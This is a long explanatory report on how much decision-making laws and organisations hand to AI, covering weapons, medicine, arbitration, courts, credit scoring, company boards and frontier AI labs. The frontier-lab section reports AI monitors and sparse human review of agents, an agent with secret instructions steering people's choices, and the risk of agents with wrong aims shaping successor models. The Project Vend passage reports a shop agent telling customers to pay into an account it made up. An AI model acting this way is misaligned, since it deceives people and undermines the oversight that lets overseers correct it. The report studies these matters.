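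Autonomous weapons might also be more accurate than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that a robot could behave better in battle because it feels no fear or anger. It could also hold its fire until it was sure of its target, since nobody dies if the enemy shoots it first. This is a reasonable argument for building cautious robots, but an army might not build them. A weapon that requires a very close match before firing spares more civilians but lets more enemies escape, and the army decides how close the match has to be. There is also little public evidence for comparing these weapons with soldiers. According to one news report, public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

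Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee accuracy. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen.

### What binds armies now

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where to send a weapon and for how long, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

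A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts operator-supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships or bases and target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive therefore requires people to decide whether to adopt a weapon, but not whether to fire it. It binds people inside the department, and a later secretary could change it without Congress's approval.

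No treaty reserves the decision to fire for people either. Campaigners had hoped this would begin to change in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

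The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

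The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most of them want. The month before, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as campaigners and supportive governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they are among the countries best able to build autonomous weapons. A treaty without them might still make the weapons less acceptable. In the meantime, the ordinary law of war applies to autonomous weapons.

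### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that is not legally binding and included no inspections. Even so, rivals rarely agree publicly on any limit to military AI.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government had already made a more detailed promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress has since made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. China has published much less about how it would apply the principle of human control.

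The word "informing" matters because whoever reports an attack can greatly influence the response. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The system had probably registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Although Petrov had no authority to launch anything, he effectively controlled what his superiors heard.

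Biden and Xi's statement doesn't clearly prevent an AI from doing Petrov's job. A president might still make the final decision, but a Russian missile can reach the United States in about half an hour, leaving only minutes to question the warning. Suppose the warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack comes once a century. Ten out of eleven alarms would then be false, and a president who trusts the system because it has never missed an attack could start a nuclear war by mistake. It seems sensible to keep experienced people in charge of the warning as well as the launch, and to give them evidence from several independent sensors.

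### Refusing a treatment and renewing a prescription

Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, applies when an insurer wants to refuse a claim or a prior authorisation because the treatment isn't medically necessary. The insurer's medical director must first review the refusal individually, exercise "independent medical judgment", and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

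An earlier version of the act in the Arizona Legislature prohibited using AI to deny a claim or a prior authorisation, but the final act doesn't mention AI. The final wording is in some ways better, because it also covers a director who simply copies a junior colleague's recommendation, and no insurer can escape it by arguing that its software isn't AI. But software can still read the file, recommend refusal and draft the letter, as long as the director makes up her own mind before the letter goes out.

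The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law as preventing AI from being the final decision-maker. That is right about formal authority, but who decides in practice depends on how courts and regulators interpret "solely" and "independent". A director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at one page of the patient's record has used two sources but hardly exercised independent judgement.

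Arizona reserves insurers' refusals for a person and also lets patients appeal them. According to the Arizona House of Representatives, insurers must offer an expedited review, an initial appeal and an external independent review, and the medical director must sign a written explanation of the refusal.

California has a broader rule for treatment itself. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, although it lets them use AI for advice.

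Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without requiring a doctor to approve each one. The system asks the patient questions and sends doubtful cases to a doctor. It can't start a patient on a new medicine. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes some riskier groups, such as painkillers and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The pilot needs special permission from the state because ordinary prescribing rules would not allow it.

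Under the plan, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone. This test is useful but small. A system that made mistakes in 1.2% of renewals would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 250, so the state would need to keep checking a sample afterwards.

Once Utah's rule on insurance refusals takes effect, the state will let an AI renew a prescription but not refuse coverage for an operation. This distinction makes some sense because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. However, a mistaken renewal can hurt the patient, while a mistaken approval by an insurer mainly costs money. Some common blood-pressure medicines can damage a fetus, for example, so an AI that doesn't check whether a patient is now pregnant could do grave harm by approving a routine renewal.

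AI can make some diagnoses without a doctor's approval. In 2018 the American regulator authorised an autonomous system that screens for diabetic eye disease, though a specialist still decides on treatment. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go further and let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state and the federal regulator both approved it.

### Arbitrators and judges

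An arbitrator is a private judge whom both sides in a dispute agree to obey. Courts enforce an arbitrator's award and rarely reconsider whether it was right, so arbitrators come closer to final authority than most judges, whose rulings the losing side can appeal.

California's SB 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) calls SB 574 the first American state law aimed specifically at lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

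The words "any part" could cover a lot. If an arbitrator has a language model rank 4,000 emails and reads only the top 50, the model has arguably made part of the decision. But SB 574 covers only AI that generates content such as text or images, so it would probably not apply to an arbitrator who deferred just as much to a statistical model that estimates damages.

The law is less strict for judges. It directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to revisit its standard on generative AI, but the state's judicial standards are recommendations. Someone who settles a dispute over a kitchen extension therefore faces a stricter rule than a judge who can send people to prison. This difference is odd, although it is easier to defend because a defendant can appeal.

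In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), a large arbitration organisation, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises their claims and evidence, they comment on the summaries, and the AI drafts an award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs the final award.

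The human arbitrator has formal authority, but the process makes it easy to defer to the AI's draft award. She sees the AI's answer before giving her own, and the award is normally due within five business days after the parties' comments. The $2,500 filing fee has to cover her pay and the association's costs. The AI selects her from the association's list, although a party can object on grounds such as bias. The rules let the parties comment on the summaries but don't provide for showing them the draft award, so they may never learn how much she changed. The association could help by publishing how often its arbitrators reverse the AI's proposed outcome.

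It is unclear whether this service can operate in California after SB 574 takes effect. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators*, written before the bill passed, concluded that it could not. Mayer Brown leaves the question open. A defender of the service could point out that the law forbids the arbitrator to delegate, but here the parties ask the AI for a "preliminary decision" and the arbitrator decides for herself whether to accept it. An opponent could reply that a preliminary decision is part of the decision, no matter who asked for it.

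Whether an AI may decide a dispute should depend partly on the parties' consent. Two building firms that want a cheap, quick answer to a dispute over an invoice are mainly risking their own money. A consumer who accepts arbitration by clicking through a website's terms has given much less meaningful consent.

Some developers want to remove the human arbitrator. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that, under the Federal Arbitration Act as it stands, American courts can't enforce awards made without one. Without enforcement, the winner depends on the loser's willingness to pay. Evans suggests reforms to address consent, explanations, bias and accountability. Courts can also intervene when an arbitrator signs an award but leaves the reasoning to AI. Mayer Brown describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly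 delegated the decision.

India's Supreme Court has proposed much more detailed rules for judges. Its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would give judicial officers exclusive authority to decide questions of law, fact and justice, and limit AI to assisting them. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes a rule that no judicial outcome may come from algorithmic decision-making "alone".

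India's proposed court regulations would ban some uses of AI even as advice. According to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*, courts could not use AI to score the risk that a defendant will flee, predict reoffending, assess eligibility for bail or judge whether a witness is credible, and no authority could later permit these uses. Many American judges see this kind of risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant. The ban is a good way to prevent automation bias, since judges can't defer to a score they never receive. But if a score predicts better than judges do, some defendants will stay in jail unnecessarily and some dangerous ones will go free.

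The draft also makes judges solely accountable for decisions they make with AI's help. They couldn't excuse a clearly wrong decision by blaming a hallucination (something the AI made up) or an opaque system. They would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but the responsible officer could skip verification by giving written reasons. India's courts have tens of millions of pending cases, and the draft directs them to look for ways AI could reduce delays, so busy officers would be strongly tempted to use this exception.

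None of this binds Indian judges yet. The chief justice would have to bring the regulations into force for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice would have to do so for the courts below it. Gujarat's High Court already has its own policy. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the policy bans AI from any form of judicial decision-making or reasoning, not just from deciding cases alone. The Universidad de los Andes' summary, *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*, adds that people who break the rules face personal liability and disciplinary sanctions.

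### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a qualification similar to India's "alone". A company might therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, that person asked SCHUFA what information it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it didn't make decisions, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

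The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges were concerned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could question the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

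In this report's terms, SCHUFA had effective authority and the bank had formal authority, and the court attached legal duties to effective authority as well. But it is not always obvious who has effective authority. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's cut-off, and its loan officer refuses 196 of them. She may be following the score, or she may have read each file and found the same debts that lowered the score.

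A regulator could find out whether loan officers draw strongly on a score by giving them test files that are identical except for the score. If an officer refuses 196 files when the scores are low but approves 180 of them when the scores are high, she is clearly drawing strongly on the score. If she still refuses 170 of them, she is mostly relying on something else. The court didn't require such a test, but it would be more informative than asking officers whether they use their own judgement.

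The case was about credit, and it is uncertain how far courts will extend its reasoning. It could plausibly apply to a company that sells risk scores to hospitals or welfare offices, or to software that recommends whether an insurer should pay for back surgery. If it does, a signature from the insurer's physician might not be enough to avoid Article 22.

Even when Article 22 applies, it doesn't always guarantee people a human decision. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents, but it must then let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions, with suitable safeguards. The limits are tighter for sensitive information, such as health data. Article 22 is therefore partly a ban and partly a right of appeal. Someone who doesn't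 know she was refused automatically, or doesn't have time to complain, may get little from that right.

### The EU's rules for human overseers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. High-risk systems also include those that help judges or arbitrators apply the law to the facts of a case. The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

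Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. In any particular case, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They also need a way to stop it safely. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

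A provider can't make sure that a bank gives its staff enough time or authority, so the act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements are more specific than a call for "meaningful" human involvement, but most of them concern what an overseer is able to do, not whether she does it. The provider may have complied fully with Article 14 even if an overseer who could have overridden a refusal never opened the file. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since trained physicians often followed bad advice in experiments.

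Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would accept a false match 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will accept it only 4% of the time. If they make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same blurred photograph, the rate stays close to 20%. A false match in policing, migration, border control or asylum can deprive someone of their liberty, but EU or national lawmakers may lift the requirement in these fields if they consider two checks disproportionate.

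The EU agreed in 2026 to delay the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act's preamble states that final decision-making in courts "must remain a human-driven activity". That will help judges interpret the act, but a preamble doesn't create a duty by itself.

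### Reserving, reviewing and appealing

| Rule | What people must do or be able to do | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Approve most new autonomous weapons and exercise "appropriate" judgement over force | Before development and use | Yes, but only inside the department |
| Biden–Xi statement | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Before launch | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each refusal and judge it independently | Before the refusal | Yes |
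| Utah prescription pilot | Check the first renewals in each class, then handle doubtful cases | Before the medicine is renewed, in those cases | Yes, as a condition of the state's permission |
| California SB 574 | Make every part of an arbitration decision | Before the award | From January 2027 |
| AI-led arbitration rules | Review the AI's draft and sign the award | Before the award | Yes, if both parties agree to them |
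| India's draft court rules | Decide the case without AI risk scores | Before the ruling | Not yet |
| GDPR Article 22 | Reconsider permitted automated decisions on request | Usually afterwards | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14 | Be able to override or stop the system | During use | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

These rules are not always stricter when the stakes are higher. California will soon forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of a decision to AI, even in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, while no treaty specifically forbids an army to let a weapon choose whom to kill. The main reason is probably political. A country that limits its own weapons may fear an enemy that doesn't, and California faces no such threat when it regulates arbitrators.

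An appeal is most useful when someone can undo the mistake. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can often grant it a month later, so Article 22's right to contest the decision may be enough. A month's delay may be too long for a patient with a damaged nerve, so Arizona has good reason to require a doctor's judgement before an insurer refuses treatment. An appeal is useless to someone killed by a weapon, so any human control has to come before the attack.

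Rules that reserve a decision for a person are also hard to enforce without evidence that a person really made it. Neither HB 2175 nor SB 574 requires anyone to record how often the medical director or arbitrator departed from an AI's recommendation. A patient who suspects that the director merely signed the software's refusal would therefore have to prove it from the insurer's files, which she might not be able to get.

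## How much decision-making can a company hand to AI?

For most business decisions, no law requires a person to decide. A chain of garden shops, for example, can let an AI agent order its compost, and its managers can choose which orders a person should approve.

If an AI agent places 200 orders a day and a manager needs three minutes to check each one, checking takes ten hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $400 a day. If 1% of the orders are wrong and the average mistake costs $60, the mistakes cost $120 a day. Even if the manager caught every mistake, checking would cost more than three times what it saved.

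Many business decisions resemble these orders. The company can return surplus compost or correct a bad price the next morning. It can cap losses by blocking large orders, and it may be able to insure against some of the losses that remain. The owners bear the rest of the risk, which they accepted in the hope of profit.

Each of these protections has limits. A cap of $2,000 per order doesn't stop an agent from placing a thousand orders, so the company also needs a cap on total spending. Insurance works best when claims are independent, but if thousands of companies use the same AI model, a single fault could make them all claim at once. Limited liability means owners can usually lose only what they invested, so if an agent does more damage than the company can pay for, creditors and victims bear the rest.

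### People who did not accept the risk

In *AI decision-making*, an article for IBM, Bonderud (2025) quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who considers AI lending decisions relatively low-stakes. In Pearce's worst case, borrowers default and the lender has to take legal action. That is the worst case for the lender, but a family that the AI wrongly refuses a mortgage may lose a home, and the lender may never find out about the mistake.

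Companies may also check too few decisions about their workers. Suppose a warehouse company's software recommends whom to fire, and one recommendation in 100 is wrong. Each wrongful firing costs the company $5,000 to find and train a replacement, and costs the worker $15,000 in lost wages. If a proper review costs $100 and catches every error, it saves the company an average of only $50 per case, but saves the company and the worker a combined average of $200. A law that requires review can therefore be worthwhile even when the company would lose money by reviewing.

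In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The word "alone", like "solely" in Europe's data-protection law, could allow a manager to approve 50 recommended firings in an afternoon without opening a file. The law will protect workers better if courts expect managers to consider each case.

Customers who know that an AI is making the decisions can sometimes protect themselves by shopping elsewhere, but outsiders often have no way to protect themselves. If the garden chain tells its agent to dispose of old pesticides as cheaply as possible, and the agent hires a contractor who dumps them in a river, the chain saves money. A spending cap wouldn't prevent this, because the harm doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

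### A small shop and a large trading firm

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set prices and messaged with customers, while people filled the fridge.

Claude lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to send payment to an account it had made up. But the shop had started with only about $1,000, so these mistakes cost little, and Anthropic learned from them.

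In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company gave the shop newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this agent granted customers' requests for lenient treatment far more often than it refused them. Two agents built on similar models may be too agreeable in the same way, which makes one a weak check on the other.

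Some of the remaining mistakes could have affected more than the shop's budget. The agent was willing to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A spending cap isn't designed to catch either mistake, because the problem in both cases was legality rather than overspending.

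The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary shops. Many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, which most shoppers don't do. But a real shop would attract some people who wanted to steal from it.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen when an automated system has no effective cap. Its software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense. Before the stock market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, which it missed, an instruction meant for the new code activated a disused program, which kept sending orders because it couldn't detect that earlier ones had been filled.

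Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the emails weren't designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the fault made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. Investors rescued Knight a few days later and took most of the company in return.

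People were supervising the trading throughout, but they didn't understand the fault and had no quick way to stop the trading. An automatic limit wouldn't have required them to understand the fault or act quickly. If positions and losses grew at a steady rate, a $300 million limit on positions would have stopped Knight's trading after about two minutes, with a loss of about $20 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. It fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for breaking that rule. The same year, American exchanges began to use price bands that can pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far, a change they had planned before Knight's failure. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.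 Price bands mainly protect other traders, while limits on orders also protect the firm from its own errors.

Under these rules, people set limits in advance and simple software enforces them. Nobody has to approve each trade, which would be impossible at that speed. Such limits suit trading because a firm can measure its exposure in dollars. The garden chain would find it harder to write a limit that stops its agent from hiring a dishonest waste contractor.

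### Why a firm may keep the less accurate decider

Even a company that cares only about profit may not want to give authority to the better decision-maker. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) explains why by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and effective authority. In the adapted model, an AI and an employee both look for a good option, and the company chooses which has the final say. The AI's effort costs nothing extra, but the employee decides how hard to work.

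Suppose the garden chain wants a new product for the spring. With probability *E* the AI finds the product that is best for the company, which is worth *B*. With probability *e* the chain's buyer finds her own favourite, perhaps from a supplier she likes dealing with, which is worth the slightly smaller amount *αB* to the company. If only one of them finds a product, the company uses it. If neither does, the company gains nothing. When the buyer has the final say, the company's expected gain is

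*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*,

and when the AI has it, the expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The company would always do better to give the AI the final say if *e* were the same in both cases, but *e* depends on how much the buyer gains by searching. Let *b* be what her favourite product is worth to her, and *βb* what the AI's choice is worth to her. If the AI has the final say, her search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she gains (1 − *E*)*b* on average by finding a product. If she has the final say, she gains (1 − *Eβ*)*b*, which is more whenever she prefers her own choice to the AI's.

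To put numbers on this, let *E* be 80%, *B* $100,000, *α* 0.9 and *β* 0.5. Let *b* be 0.75, and let searching cost the buyer *e*²/2 in the same units. She then does best by setting *e* equal to her average gain from finding a product, which produces these results:

| Who decides | AI finds a product | Buyer finds a product | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, with no AI | – | 75% | $67,500 |
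| Buyer, with the AI's help | 80% | 45% | $84,500 |
| AI, with the buyer's help | 80% | 15% | $82,700 |

The buyer is less accurate than the AI in every row, yet the company earns the most when she has the final say and the AI helps her. Without the final say, she leaves most of the work to the AI, and neither finds anything in 17% of cases, compared with 11% when she has it. In an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school, Athey says that leaving people in charge can be worthwhile "because that motivates them to pay attention".

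The advantage disappears as the AI improves. If *E* rises to 90%, the company gains about $90,700 when the AI has the final say and $90,000 when the buyer does. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should always have authority once *E* is at least *α*, because even a buyer who always found her favourite would then be no better for the company than the AI.

A company might also prefer a worse AI. If the garden chain's AI found a good product only 20% of the time, the company would gain $67,250 with the buyer in charge and $63,200 with the AI in charge, both less than with no AI at all. The buyer would work less hard because she had help, and the AI's help would not make up for her reduced effort.

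The company might even benefit from an AI whose suggestions the buyer dislikes. If she got nothing from the AI's choice (*β* = 0), she would find a product 75% of the time, and the company's gain would rise to $87,500. Athey and colleagues call a system that a company biases for this purpose an "antagonistic AI". Miller describes an unbiased AI that antagonises a biased hiring manager, who then works harder and reads every application, but does so to make a case for people who look like him.

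The model leaves out some important things. One is that the company could pay the buyer a bonus for good finds, which might motivate her without giving her authority. The model also assumes that the buyer never mistakes a bad product for a good one, but in experiments people often replaced an AI's correct answers with wrong ones. Finally, the model excludes people outside the company, so it can't be used to determine how much care the company owes them.

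The paper is also purely theoretical, and it is hard to say how large the effect is in real companies. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on AI and workplace design and found that only 14 dealt directly with who has authority to decide. A company could test the effect by giving the final say to buyers in some shops and to the AI in others, then comparing how much work the buyers do and how much the shops earn.

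### What the board has to keep

Company law puts people at the top of every company but has few rules on how they must use AI. Under *§ 141. Board of directors* of the Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, a board manages the company's business or directs those who do, and every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The board can give much of its power to committees, but only directors can sit on them. A company's founding certificate can give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", a phrase that probably doesn't include software.

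The Delaware Code is less explicit about officers, such as a chief executive, and doesn't say that they must be natural persons. This omission doesn't let a company appoint an AI as its chief executive, because an AI system is not a legal person of any kind. But a human chief executive could leave nearly all her decisions to an AI, as long as the board allowed it.

Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. If a finance director presents an AI's forecast as her own report, the board can probably rely on it. If the AI sends the forecast straight to the board, the directors' protection is less clear, because the law refers to a "person" with professional or expert competence.

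British law is looser about who can be a director. *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006) requires at least one director to be a natural person. According to the official note on *Section 155* (2006), the others can be any legal person, including another company. A later amendment would require all directors to be natural persons, with some exceptions, but by August 2026 it was in force only for specified purposes. An AI couldn't be a director under either version, but a company run by one human with an AI's help could sit on another company's board.

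British directors have wide powers to delegate. The standard articles for public companies, which a company can replace with its own, let directors give any of their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, and take them back at any time (*Directors may delegate*). A few decisions must stay with the board. It can't, for example, let a committee authorise a director's conflict of interest (Greenwoods, *can a director delegate their powers and responsibilities*).

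Each director must also exercise independent judgement. The official note on *Section 173* (2006) explains that directors may not subordinate their powers to the will of others unless the company's constitution allows it. They can still rely on advice, the law firm RPC says in *Oscars 2026*, if they judge for themselves whether to follow it. The same should apply to advice from an AI. If the garden chain's AI recommends closing ten shops, the directors may agree, but they should be able to explain why closing them makes sense.

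The law reserves a few decisions for directors and expects them to supervise the rest, so a board may let AI agents set every price in every shop. People discussing AI often quote a much stricter rule, that a computer "must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable. They usually attribute it to a 1979 IBM training document.

The only public evidence for that origin is one photograph of a page and its owner's account. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the line to this photograph, which a Twitter user shared in February 2017. The page reportedly turned up among the work papers of someone's father, and the user said that it came from internal IBM training. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist couldn't find a copy after several searches, although IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never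 reached the archives. On IBM's website, Bonderud credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further reference. The page may well be genuine, but nothing suggests that the line was ever IBM's policy.

A computer can't be accountable, but that doesn't rule out letting it decide, because a manager can be accountable for that choice, just as Knight's managers were accountable for software that traded by itself. The argument is more convincing as a warning that nobody may end up accountable. Pearce tells Bonderud that when a whole organisation shares accountability, often no one has it. A company can reduce this danger by naming, for each AI agent, one person who is accountable for it and can switch it off.

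### The companies that build AI

The companies that develop the most advanced AI may make the highest-stakes business decisions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examine how far these companies have delegated their own research to AI agents. They distinguish between delegating the work, the review of that work, and the decisions.

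Agents already do much of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and OpenAI reports 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

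Companies have a strong reason to hand more work to AI. If a research project would take people 100 days, and AI does 90 days of that work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, ten of which are human work. If AI takes over another five days of the work, the project takes just under six. The more of a project a company has already automated, the more it speeds up the project by handing over the remaining work. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input.

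**Review** has also moved largely to AI. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the companies' own reports that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions reached human reviewers. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of records, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people would read about one in every one or two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

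Such a small share doesn't by itself show that review is failing. Banks don't ask employees to read every card payment, and reviewers learn more from 50 records that look suspicious than from 50 random ones. The number of serious problems that both the monitors and the people miss matters more. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outsiders have tested some of the AI monitors by planting problems, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers.

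A company also has to act on the problems it notices. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the agent's run for another two and a half hours. Since the review began quickly, giving the first reviewer the power to pause a run immediately might have helped more than adding reviewers.

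Companies have delegated decisions least. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the general direction of research and make the important go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. In their summary, they make the more alarming claim that companies are increasingly handing off such decisions. They base this on the 26% of work that Claude leads, but people still approve the results of that work. The body of the report is more convincing, although it also relies mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

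Go/no-go decisions about releasing AI models meet almost none of the conditions that make delegation reasonable elsewhere. A company can't reliably undo the release of a dangerous model or cap the harm with a spending limit, and the public hasn't accepted the risk. An agent with the wrong aims could also influence how the company trains and tests its next model, which could then inherit those aims when it might otherwise have detected them. Nobody knows how likely this is, but having an agent approve a release instead of a person saves only a little time.

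However, a person's approval may not mean much. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose with help from an AI agent that had secret instructions to favour one option. They chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, an executive who knows a new model only through reports written by AI agents is in a similar position.

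Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, either in public reports or directly to the government. The list might include large training runs, releases, and any weakening of agent oversight. Companies would also report every case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway, and independent assessors would check the reports. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but it has not said which ones.

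Publishing the list would cost little and reveal few trade secrets. A company could still make its list short or vague, but outsiders could compare it with competitors' lists and see when the company quietly removed something.

Showing that the people on the list really decide would be harder. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring how many of them people reject. That works for airport security officers, who screen thousands of bags and sometimes see fake weapons inserted into the X-ray images. But if a company makes only 20 reserved decisions a year, planting 20 flawed proposals would make half the proposals its executives saw fake, and would still give only a rough estimate of the rejection rate. For decisions this rare, the company could instead have its executives write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and let an outside assessor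 read both.

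## Can political decisions be handed to AI?

A citizen who dislikes how her government uses AI can't leave the country as easily as a shareholder can sell her shares in a company. She has to obey its laws and pay its taxes even if she voted against the people who made them. A government therefore needs a better justification for giving an AI authority over her than a shop needs for letting one order stock.

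Some decisions need a stronger justification than others. For unemployment benefits, politicians first choose a goal, such as how much to spend on people without work rather than on hospitals. A legislature then passes a law, which might reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above $200 a fortnight. Finally, an official or a computer applies the law to work out each claimant's payment.

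### When better results are a good argument

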